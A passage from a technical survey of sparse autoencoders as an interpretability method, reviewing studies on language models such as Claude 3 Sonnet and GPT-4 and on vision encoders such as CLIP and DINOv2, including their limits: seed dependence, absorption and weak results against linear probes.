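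Real dictionaries are far from that limit, and sparsity often helps. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* measured how similar the images that activate a unit are. Even when the SAE for CLIP's last layer had only as many latents as the layer had neurons, about 90% of the latents scored higher than the neurons. The code had no more dimensions than the activation vector, so the improvement can't have come from extra dimensions. Gao and colleagues were more reserved about their own SAEs, and wrote that a large fraction of the randomly chosen activations they examined, especially in GPT-4, were not yet adequately monosemantic.

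Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* that, without further assumptions, many different dictionaries can explain the same data. SAEs trained from different random starting points often learn substantially different dictionaries, so a latent that looks monosemantic in one run may have no counterpart in the next.

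## What sparse features showed in language models, and where they fell short

The training objective doesn't guarantee monosemantic latents, so researchers have to check what each dictionary contains. They did most of this checking on language models. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found thousands of latents with a clear meaning and made SAEs a standard tool. Researchers later examined the limits of the method, including whether a second training run produces the same latents and whether a simpler method would work better.

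### Small models, 2023

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They mainly used activations from the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. To score many latents, they had GPT-4 describe each one from passages that activate it. A language model then used the description to predict the latent's activations on other passages, and the latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

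One evaluation compared the scores of 150 sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents with those of single neurons, random directions, and directions from two older statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). The latents came from dictionaries twice as large as the activation vector. They scored much higher in early layers, but were about level with ICA by layer 4 and offered almost no improvement in the final layer.

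The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. According to GPT-4's description, the latent that scored 0.57 responded to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns. A latent can therefore score fairly well without being monosemantic.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect what the model writes. They used sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives someone a snack, so that the next word should be "Bob". They ran the model on a version with Vanessa in Bob's place and saved the latents' values. Then they ran it on the original sentence and moved a chosen set $F$ of latents to the saved values:

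$$h' = h+\sum_{j\in F}(\bar z_j-z_j)\,d_j$$

Here $z_j$ is a latent's value on the original sentence, $\bar z_j$ is its saved value and $d_j$ is its direction. If $F$ contains the latents that carry the name, the model's predictions should shift toward "Vanessa". In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, producing this shift took fewer SAE latents than PCA directions. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage. But sparser dictionaries reconstructed activations less accurately, so their edits could not bring the predictions as close to the target.

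A month later, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported a more detailed study of an even simpler network. The team, at Anthropic, had first tried to train language models without superposition, in some cases by letting only one neuron be active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic, because responding to several contexts can lower a network's loss. For example, a network might have one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron is active in only one context, the network predicts that word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3$, or about 0.82. If the neuron is active in two contexts, the network always guesses between two words and the loss falls to $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

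They then trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer network with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and they examined one with 4,096 most closely.

One latent that Bricken and colleagues studied responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active. No neuron was as specific to Arabic script, and the one that correlated best with the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Setting the latent to zero made the network worse at predicting Arabic text.

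They had chosen this latent because it was easy to check. To see how typical it was, one of them rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic judging only by their strongest examples. The median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable and 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis. This was a small test with a single rater, who was also an author. In an automated test, Claude received a description of a latent or neuron and judged whether it makes a given word more likely to come next. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

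Bricken and colleagues also saw latents split as dictionaries grew. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one responded to base64, a format that writes computer data as strings of letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096, three did. One preferred letters and another preferred digits. The third responded to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text, though at first it seemed to follow no rule. The researchers had not expected a network with 512 neurons to distinguish these strings.

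### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

It was unclear whether these methods would work on large models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Dead latents became a serious problem as the dictionaries grew, rising from 2% of latents in the smallest to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest.

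The best-known latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other monuments and similar bridges. It also activated on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages. When the researchers held it at ten times its maximum value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

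A latent for errors in computer code gave stronger evidence, because researchers could vary its input systematically. It was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on a division by zero, which involves no misspelling. Raising the latent's activation on correct code made the model produce a false error message. Lowering it on faulty code made the model give the output that correct code would have produced.

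Templeton and colleagues picked these latents by hand, but they also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. Using the kind of automated scoring described above, they found the latents significantly more interpretable on average. The latents also didn't simply duplicate neurons, since 82% of the latents they sampled had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in the data. A concept had about an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents,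 so the threshold was slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all the features in every layer with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model had.

A dictionary that has no latent for a concept may still represent it through a combination of other latents. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, but a researcher who searched the dictionary for a New York City latent wouldn't find one.

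OpenAI's study followed in June 2024. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens of activations from GPT-4. Larger SAEs did better on most of their tests, including a search for a latent tracking each of 61 known distinctions, such as positive versus negative sentiment. But when they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, the model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

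Researchers usually report this test by comparing the damage from the SAE with the damage from setting the activations to zero, which makes the result look much better. On that scale, the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the performance. Gao and colleagues objected that zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Bricken and colleagues had used a similar comparison to report that their main dictionary recovered 79% of what the network's layer of neurons contributed. The two percentages aren't comparable, because zeroing that layer does less damage than zeroing a residual stream.

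Gao and colleagues also warned of an "illusion" of interpretability when descriptions are too broad. One feature in earlier work was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covered every use of "stop" still scored well, because it predicted all the cases where the feature was active and was rarely penalised for wrongly predicting activity on other uses of the word. They expected this problem to get worse with larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific.

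### Latents from text that respond to images

Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images as well as text, but Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text. The latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was still active on photographs of the bridge. The other latents they had examined in detail by then, including those for brain science and tourist attractions, were also active on relevant images. The researchers described many of the features they found as multimodal.

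This is evidence that the model shares some concepts between modalities. The SAE was trained without image data, so the link between the photograph and the name must come from the model. Halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a picture of the bridge and a sentence about it must both produce activations with a large enough component along the latent's encoder direction.

But each latent measures only one direction, and the two activation vectors could differ greatly in other directions. Suppose a sentence about the bridge has the activation vector $(1,0,0)$, a photograph of it has $(1,0,3)$, and the latent's value is the first entry. That value is 1 in both cases, although the cosine between the vectors is only 0.32. If the text data never used the third entry, an SAE trained on that data would have no direction for it. Its best reconstruction of the photograph's vector would be $(1,0,0)$, which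 misses 90% of the squared length. A text-trained SAE can therefore detect the bridge in a photograph and still leave out most of what the model represents about the picture.

The examples also don't show how common such latents are, because the researchers chose latents with clear meanings. The examples don't show that the latents are monosemantic on images, either. Templeton and colleagues measured how reliably each latent indicated its concept by having Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations, all from the text data. An equivalent test for images would take a random sample of the pictures that activate the bridge latent and count how many show the bridge. The steering examples used text prompts too, so they don't test whether the model relies on the latent when it answers questions about a photograph.

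### Another seed, another dictionary

If an SAE uncovers the features a model really uses, training it again from a different random seed should give roughly the same dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found some evidence for this. They trained a second copy of their one-layer network with a different seed, trained a separate SAE on it, and found each latent's closest match in the new dictionary. The median correlation was 0.72 between matched latents, compared with 0.46 between matched neurons, and the Arabic latent had a correlation of 0.91 with its match.

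In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same language model and data, changing only the random seed. For a layer of Llama 3 8B and dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. They also found this seed dependence in other models. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity.

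The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Bricken and colleagues used the more stable type of SAE and a much smaller dictionary, and even then half of their latents had no match better than the median of 0.72. They suggested that two dictionaries may divide the same inputs differently. For example, one run might split base64 strings into letters and digits, while another splits them by what they encode. Both sets of latents would describe something real, but they would not be counted as matches.

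Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses. That seems right, and it limits what researchers can infer from a single dictionary. They can show that a latent tracks a concept and affects the output, but they can't conclude that the model lacks a concept just because the dictionary has no latent for it, or that the model represents a concept as two just because the dictionary has two latents for it.

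### Gaps in a latent's coverage

The Arabic latent failed to respond to the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another latent specific to Arabic script was active in exactly those places. This resembles absorption, the problem that Matryoshka SAEs are meant to reduce. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied absorption systematically in *A is for Absorption*.

The task was to identify the first letter of a word, which has a known right answer for every word. Some latents in the dictionaries appeared to mean "starts with S" and were active on most such words. But one of these latents was not active on "short", which had its own latent, like "Lily" in the earlier example.

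A calculation shows how much the sparsity penalty favors this. Let $g$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $s$ the direction for everything else about "short". Suppose both have length one, they are at right angles, and the activation vector for "short" is $g+s$. An SAE with one latent for $g$ and one for $s$ gives each the value 1 and incurs an L1 penalty of $2\lambda$. If the second latent's direction is instead $(g+s)/\sqrt2$, that latent alone reconstructs the vector with a value of $\sqrt2$, and the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so the SAE whose "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short" has the lower loss.

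The encoder can produce the gap with a single dot product. If the "starts with S" latent has encoder weights $g-s$, its reading is

$$(g-s)\cdot(g+s)=0$$

for "short". For "sand", whose vector is $g$ plus some direction at right angles to both $g$ and $s$, the reading is still 1. Anyone who checks the latent's active examples will find only words that start with S and may conclude that it is a perfect detector. The gap becomes visible only when one starts from a list of words that begin with S and looks for the ones that fail to activate it.

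Most early evaluations checked whether a concept was present when its latent was active. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure how reliably a latent responds when its concept is present, because an unbiased sample of text about a concept is difficult to collect. Chanin and colleagues found that latents sometimes fail to respond when their concept is present, and that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not solve this problem.

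### Random networks also look interpretable

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights and scored the latents with the usual automated method. The scores were similar to those for trained models, even though a network with random weights has no learned concepts for an SAE to find.

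Bricken and colleagues had tried a version of this test in 2023. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer network and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". The researchers couldn't interpret the others, which responded to seemingly arbitrary subsets of contexts such as computer code. They concluded that training had given the original network a richer structure than the text alone contained.

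The single-token latents help explain how both results can be true. Even a random network starts from a fixed vector for each token, and traces of that vector remain in later activations, where an SAE can find them. A latent that responds only to the word "span" is very easy to describe. Automated scores measure how well a description predicts a latent's activations, even if the latent represents nothing the network had to learn. A high average score is therefore weak evidence about a model unless a random network scores lower.

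The objection weakens the evidence from descriptions much more than the evidence from interventions, such as the experiments on the code-error latent. An SAE learns from the activations at one layer and gets no information about what later layers do with them. So if removing the Arabic latent makes the network worse specifically at predicting Arabic text, that effect reflects how the trained network uses that direction.

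### Simpler methods often work better

Templeton and colleagues compared their latents with directions that take much less compute to find. They took the few examples they had used to find a latent and subtracted the activations for those without the concept from the activations for those with it. They couldn't interpret the resulting directions from the text that activated them, and adding the directions usually failed to change the model's behaviour as intended. The comparison covered a handful of examples, and they cautioned that it didn't show that subtraction methods like this are useless in general.

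Comparisons with more data have favoured the simple methods. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained classifiers for 113 tasks, either on SAE latents or directly on a model's activations. They included conditions where SAEs might help, such as very few examples, incorrect labels or test data that differ from the training data. The latents gave no consistent advantage. An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so the latents can't contain any information that the activations lack, and they usually lose some. They could help only by making the information easier to learn from.

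*AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tested concept detection and steering on two Gemma 2 models and found that SAEs were not competitive at either task. The best detection method subtracted the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it, much as Templeton and colleagues had done with a few examples. The best steering method was to ask for the concept in the prompt.

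In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had developed JumpReLU SAEs, published negative results of its own. A linear probe on the raw activations detected harmful intent in users' requests almost perfectly, even for kinds of request absent from its training data. Classifiers built on SAE latents did worse on these unfamiliar requests. The team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

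The choice of latents explains part of the steering result. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguished latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that make the model write about it. Few latents did both well. When they selected latents by their effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. A latent's description usually comes from the inputs that activate it, so it is a poor guide to the latent's effect in steering.

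The poor classification results are a stronger objection to sparse features, because a linear probe takes less compute and is at least as accurate when someone already knows which concept they want to detect and has labelled examples.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

The main defence of SAEs is that these comparisons test the wrong use. They all start from a known concept, whereas an SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument, and Templeton and colleagues had made a similar one earlier. A dictionary has to be trained only once, after which a few prompts are often enough to find relevant latents, while a probe needs new labelled data for each concept.

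For example, until an SAE latent drew attention to base64 that decodes to ordinary text, nobody would have collected labelled strings to train a probe for it. After that, a researcher could have labelled some strings and trained a probe, which would probably have been a better detector than the latent. The negative results are compatible with using SAEs to discover concepts and probes to detect them. Discovery is much harder to score than classification, though, because there is no list of unknown concepts to check the results against.

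Benchmarks have begun to test more than reconstruction and sparsity. *SAEBench* (2025), by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, evaluates SAEs on eight measures, including absorption and how well latents separate concepts. Better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably improve results on the practical tests. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, were much better at separating concepts despite weaker reconstruction.

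Despite its change of priorities, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, a collection of trained dictionaries for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes SAEs, which reconstruct a layer's activations, and transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input. Researchers without a large computing budget can use such collections to study latents they couldn't have trained themselves.

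Training has also become more accessible. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, released open software for cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent from one layer can also help reconstruct later layers. They trained one on Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours, on one machine with eight graphics processors. This transcoder had 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers, or 1,048,576 in total, the same number as the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. However, Llama-3.2-1B is a small model, and the number of latents doesn't measure their quality. In tests on this model and GPT-2, the transcoders explained about 70 to 80% of the variance.

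### What an SAE for images and text inherits

Adding images doesn't change the SAE's objective, so a multimodal SAE has the same problems: dependence on the random seed, absorption, missing rare concepts, and no guarantee that a latent is monosemantic. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) provide evidence of the last problem in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*. They trained ordinary SAEs on image patches and text tokens from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a generative vision-language model, and found that one latent that seemed to stand for a park bench was also active on patches of grass. At layer 15, their monosemanticity score was 0.492 on images and 0.869 on text. Comparing images is a different task from comparing texts, so part of this gap may come from the measure.

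Liao and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty to the objective that encourages patches in the same region of an image to share latents and patches in different regions to use different ones. At layer 15, the average overlap between a latent's active patches and the matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594, where 1 would be a perfect match. The new SAE explained over 99% of the variance in the activations, yet many of its latents still fit the objects in the picture poorly.

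Absorption could be especially misleading with two modalities. In the calculation above, let $g$ stand for "dog" and $s$ for whatever distinguishes a photographed dog from a written one. The penalty is again lower when a separate latent represents photographed dogs and the general "dog" latent stays at zero on photographs. The model would then appear to have two dog concepts, although its activations for both modalities contain the direction $g$. A different seed might produce a different division, so a claim that a model separates or shares a concept needs support from several training runs and from a test on the model's activations.

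The controls used for language models also apply to vision-language models. An image encoder with random weights still passes on some information about colour and brightness, so latents that respond to red or dark pictures don't show that the encoder has learned a concept. When labelled pictures and sentences about dogs are available, a linear probe is still the baseline that sparse latents need to outperform.

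## What monosemantic features look like in vision models

Researchers were matching neurons in image networks to concepts years before they trained SAEs on language models. Images suit this work because people can mark where a concept appears in a photograph and compare that with where a neuron is active. A convolutional network, the usual image network before transformers, computes an activation vector at every position of a grid over the image, so each neuron produces a map of its activity.

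### Scoring neurons against labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared these maps with labels from a dataset called Broden, which covered more than a thousand concepts. They built it by combining several collections of photographs in which objects, parts, materials and other concepts were already labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, and adding a colour name for every pixel.

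For each neuron $k$, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. The area above this level forms a mask $M_k(x)$ on each picture $x$, and the labelled area for a concept $c$ forms another, $L_c(x)$. The score is the area where the two overlap, divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

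A neuron counted as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04. This is a low threshold, since an overlap of about 8% is enough when the neuron's masks and the concept's regions cover equal areas. However, the fixed activation level limits the scores for common concepts. Eleven colour names cover all the pixels, so the average colour covers about 9% of them. A neuron's masks cover about 0.5%, so even a neuron that is active only on that colour can't score much above 0.055.

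As a check, people judged the labels for a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that was trained to recognise places. They accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people for the last convolutional layer. They accepted only 37% of the automatic labels for the first layer, because Broden had few suitable words for simple patterns.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether neurons match concepts better than arbitrary directions do. They applied a random rotation to the 256-dimensional activation space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. A rotation preserves all the information, but the number of distinct concepts that at least one unit detected fell by 80%. Neurons in this network therefore match concepts much better than random directions do. Other directions may match concepts even better, but finding them requires a search, such as training an SAE.

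A neuron can score high without being monosemantic. The masks include only the strongest 0.5% of activations, and each neuron receives one label even if it meets the threshold for several concepts. In a version of InceptionV1 trained on places, one high-scoring neuron was active on both white ellipsoids and jets.

### Images made to activate a neuron

Feature visualisation, the method that produced the images of whiskers and car fronts for neuron 4e:55, doesn't need labels. Researchers start with random noise, calculate how each pixel affects the neuron's activation, and repeatedly adjust the pixels to increase it (*Feature Visualization*, 2017). A photograph may contain many things that merely accompany what the neuron responds to, and optimisation helps separate the two.

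Without further constraints, the result is an image full of fine noise that activates the neuron strongly but resembles nothing in a real photograph. Researchers suppress the noise by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or by slightly shifting, rotating or rescaling the image before each step. They can also use a learned model of realistic images, but this makes it hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study.

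A single optimised image can also be misleading because it shows only one way to activate a neuron. For one neuron, the image contained eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers optimised several images to differ from each other while still activating the neuron, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron mainly responded to fur. Photographs that activated the neuron supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

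### Curve detectors that were not neurons

Each curve neuron in InceptionV1 responds to curves at a particular angle, but some angles have no neuron. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used SAEs to look for the missing detectors among directions in activation space. The SAEs were trained on five early layers, with dictionaries two to eight times as large as the activation vectors. Gorton measured how the latents responded to artificial curves of many angles and radii. Some latents closely matched known curve neurons, and others responded at angles that no neuron covered. A researcher who examined only neurons would have concluded that the network had no detectors for these angles.

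Another neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations. Of the three latents most closely tied to it, two responded to one orientation each and the third responded to both. Gorton suspected an SAE error and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the double-curve latent's maximum activation fell and those of the single-curve latents rose. The two curves probably appear separately most of the time, because if they often appeared together, a stronger penalty should have favoured the double-curve latent, as in the "red triangle" example. The result also shows that whether a dictionary contains a "double curve" feature depends partly on the sparsity penalty the researcher chooses.

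Gorton calls the work "a very early report" and presents selected examples rather than rating a random sample. In the two deepest layers, the SAEs covered only one branch, a group of neurons that share a filter size. Later experiments showed that many features are spread across branches, so the SAEs missed some of them.

### One vector per picture or one per patch

Researchers who train an SAE on a vision transformer also have to choose which tokens to train it on. The ViT-B/16 version of CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into 196 patches and adds a class token, whose final vector becomes the image embedding that CLIP compares with captions. An SAE trained on class tokens can show that a picture contains a dog, while one trained on patch tokens can also show where the dog is.

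In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE called PatchSAE on all 197 tokens. It had 49,152 latents and reconstructed activations from layer 11 of 12. A latent for hens, for example, was active on the part of each picture that showed the hen. To describe a whole picture, they counted the patches on which each latent exceeded a small threshold. This count depends partly on size, so a hen that fills the frame scores much higher than one in the distance.

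The choice of token also affects the training data. ImageNet's training photographs provide 1.28 million class-token vectors but about 250 million patch vectors. Neighbouring patches of sky or grass are nearly alike, so the patches don't contain 196 times as much information. With the same sparsity penalty, an SAE trained only on class tokens had about 25 active latents per token, while PatchSAE had about 149 and a reconstruction error nearly three times as high. Patch vectors therefore seem harder to describe with a few latents, although a difference in scale between the two kinds of vector could explain part of the gap.

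Latents also changed with depth. For a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, the top latents at layer 11 represented the bridge, while those at layers 5 and 8 responded to its triangular shape. The top latents at layer 2 were harder to interpret and seemed to depend on the selected patch alone. Position may partly explain this, because a vision transformer adds a vector to each patch to encode its position in the grid. An SAE has to reconstruct that vector too, so some latents could represent a position in the picture, such as the top edge. A researcher looking only for objects might mistake such a latent for noise.

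PatchSAE kept most of the information that CLIP needs for classification. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet was 68.25% with its own activations and 64.82% with PatchSAE's reconstructions of them. Removing the latents most often active for an image's class reduced accuracy sharply, while removing the same number of random latents made little difference.

### Judging features by eye

Researchers usually begin with the photographs that activate a latent most, but these may have several things in common. Pictures of koalas are also likely to show grey fur and eucalyptus leaves, and the latent might respond to any of the three. In text, researchers can change one word and leave the rest alone, as Templeton and colleagues did with the misspelled variable. Removing only the fur from a photograph is much harder.

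Patch maps help, because a latent that is active only on the leaves probably doesn't represent koalas. But they aren't conclusive. By layer 11, each patch's vector contains information from the rest of the picture, so a patch of leaves may activate the latent because a koala is beside it.

Lim and colleagues supplemented visual inspection with a measure called label entropy. If $p_c$ is the share of a latent's total activation that comes from pictures in class $c$, the entropy is

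$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

A latent active only on pictures labelled "hen" has a label entropy of 0, and one equally active on four classes has an entropy of $\ln 4$ (about 1.39). Many latents that were rarely active and had high entropy were uninterpretable. But even a monosemantic latent for blue has high entropy, because blue things belong to many classes. Label entropy therefore measures how closely a latent follows ImageNet's classes, whereas the newer MonoSemanticity score compares the pictures rather than their labels.

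### Testing a description with an edit

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) treat a latent's description as a hypothesis to test experimentally. They trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on patch vectors from layer 11 of CLIP's image encoder and of DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta trained on images without captions.

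The researchers edited a latent by changing its value and shifting the activation vector along the latent's direction by the corresponding amount, as Cunningham and colleagues did in the sentence about Alice and Bob. In one example, they selected the wing of a blue jay and found a latent that seemed to represent blue feathers. When they suppressed it, a classifier for 200 bird species changed its prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. Suppressing a latent for a black necklace-like marking changed the prediction from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler, which lacks the marking.

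They also used DINOv2's activations to label each part of a scene. When they suppressed a latent for sand in every patch, the labels for the sandy area changed to "earth, ground" and "water", while the other labels stayed nearly the same. In a street scene, suppressing a latent for cars also removed a van, so the latent was broader than its description.

These experiments give better evidence than a set of photographs, but they are selected examples. Stevens and colleagues don't report how often an edit has the expected effect, or what happens when they suppress an unrelated latent by the same amount. They also chose the SAEs' sparsity and learning rate by inspecting the resulting features, and this may have favoured features that look clear to people.

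Comparing the CLIP and DINOv2 dictionaries suggested that captions change what an image encoder learns. One CLIP latent responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 latent also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps. Another CLIP latent responded to crashes in both photographs and cartoons, whereas in DINOv2 these pictures activated several latents for simpler visual patterns.

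*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a rough comparison of image encoders connected to language models. It reports an average of about 5 different top-activating image tokens per picture across layers for CLIP, 8 for I-JEPA and 9 for DINOv2. I-JEPA and DINOv2 were trained without captions. The study interprets the higher numbers as more active concepts per picture. That would fit with CLIP having fewer, broader features, but the token count is only indirect evidence about concepts. CLIP and DINOv2 were also trained on different sets of images, so the captions may not explain the whole difference.

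### Different seeds and archetypal dictionaries

The missing Brazil latent would be stronger evidence if DINOv2 gave the same dictionary in every training run, but it doesn't. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained TopK SAEs on more than 250 million DINOv2 tokens, changing only the random seed. They paired the directions of two dictionaries one to one, using the pairing $\pi$ that gives the highest average cosine:

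$$\text{Stability} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i\cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

Identical dictionaries would score 1, and these scored about 0.5. Fel and colleagues suggest that, as a first approximation, half of the concepts remain and half are new. This can't be confirmed from the average, which would also be 0.5 if every direction had moved by 60 degrees. Either way, the dictionary a vision SAE learns depends on the random seed, as it does for language models. Older methods of building dictionaries were more stable but reconstructed activations less accurately.

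An ordinary SAE can place its directions anywhere in activation space. Fel and colleagues proposed the archetypal SAE, in which every direction has to be a weighted average of real activation vectors $h_1,\dots,h_N$:

$$d_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ij}\,h_j,\qquad w_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j} w_{ij}=1$$

The directions therefore stay within the convex hull of the data, the region the data occupy, so they can vary less between runs. This made the dictionaries about as stable as those from the older methods.

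The constraint can also exclude a correct direction. Suppose that dogs appear only on grass or on a sofa, with activation vectors $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$, where the first entry stands for "dog". Every weighted average of the two has the form $(1,\,t,\,1-t)$, so none equals the pure dog direction $(1,0,0)$. A relaxed version, which allows directions slightly outside the hull, matched ordinary SAEs in reconstruction and remained stable. A constrained SAE could be stable but repeat the same error in every run, so Fel and colleagues also tested whether the dictionaries recover known classification directions and separate artificial mixtures of images. They report that the relaxed version found more structured features.

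### One code for several encoders

Running the same SAE twice tests only the dictionary. To study whether different image encoders learn the same concepts, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one sparse code on the final layers of three encoders. DINOv2 learned from images alone, SigLIP from images with captions, and the third, a vision transformer, from ImageNet's class labels.

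Each encoder's activations have their own coordinates, so each encoder gets its own SAE encoder and decoder, but all three share the list of latents. At each training step, the procedure picks one model $i$ at random, turns its activations for a batch of pictures into codes $z^{(i)}$, and uses these codes to reconstruct the activations of all three models:

$$L=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big\lVert h^{(j)}-W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}\,z^{(i)}\big\rVert$$

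A latent that describes only DINOv2's activations does not reduce the error for the other two models, so training favours latents that reduce it for all three. Latents shared by all three models tended to be more important, and included colours, basic shapes, the difference between foreground and background, animal parts and whole objects. Because the three encoders were trained so differently, features they all share are unlikely to depend on captions.

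DINOv2 also had features that the other models lacked. Joint training found some shared features that were absent from SAEs trained on one model at a time, although different random seeds could also explain their absence.

Joint training can also link different features just because they often occur together. If waves and surfers usually appear in the same photographs, a latent could respond to waves in one model and help reconstruct surfers in another. Feature visualisation offers a way to look for such mismatches. Thasarathan and colleagues optimise a separate image for each model to activate the same shared latent, then compare the images.

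### What the image encoder shows about the text side

Methods for vision models apply directly to CLIP's image encoder, but which tokens matter depends on the larger model that contains the encoder. LLaVA takes the patch vectors as input, so a dictionary of class-token features could leave out details that LLaVA uses.

Lim and colleagues' work on adaptation shows how much an SAE on the image encoder can miss about the text side. They studied MaPLe, a method that adapts CLIP to a new task by adding a few learned tokens to both encoders while leaving CLIP's own weights unchanged. For each class, they used PatchSAE to find the most active latents before and after adaptation:

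| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Latents highly active both times | Latents that dropped out | Latents that became highly active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 56.3% | 88.1% | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Food | 84.9% | 87.3% | 11.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Textures | 53.1% | 75.2% | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 |
| Satellite images | 42.6% | 73.1% | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 |

The latent counts are averages per class. For flowers, accuracy rose by more than 30 percentage points even though almost none of the top latents changed. Lim and colleagues concluded that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes, with satellite images as the main exception.

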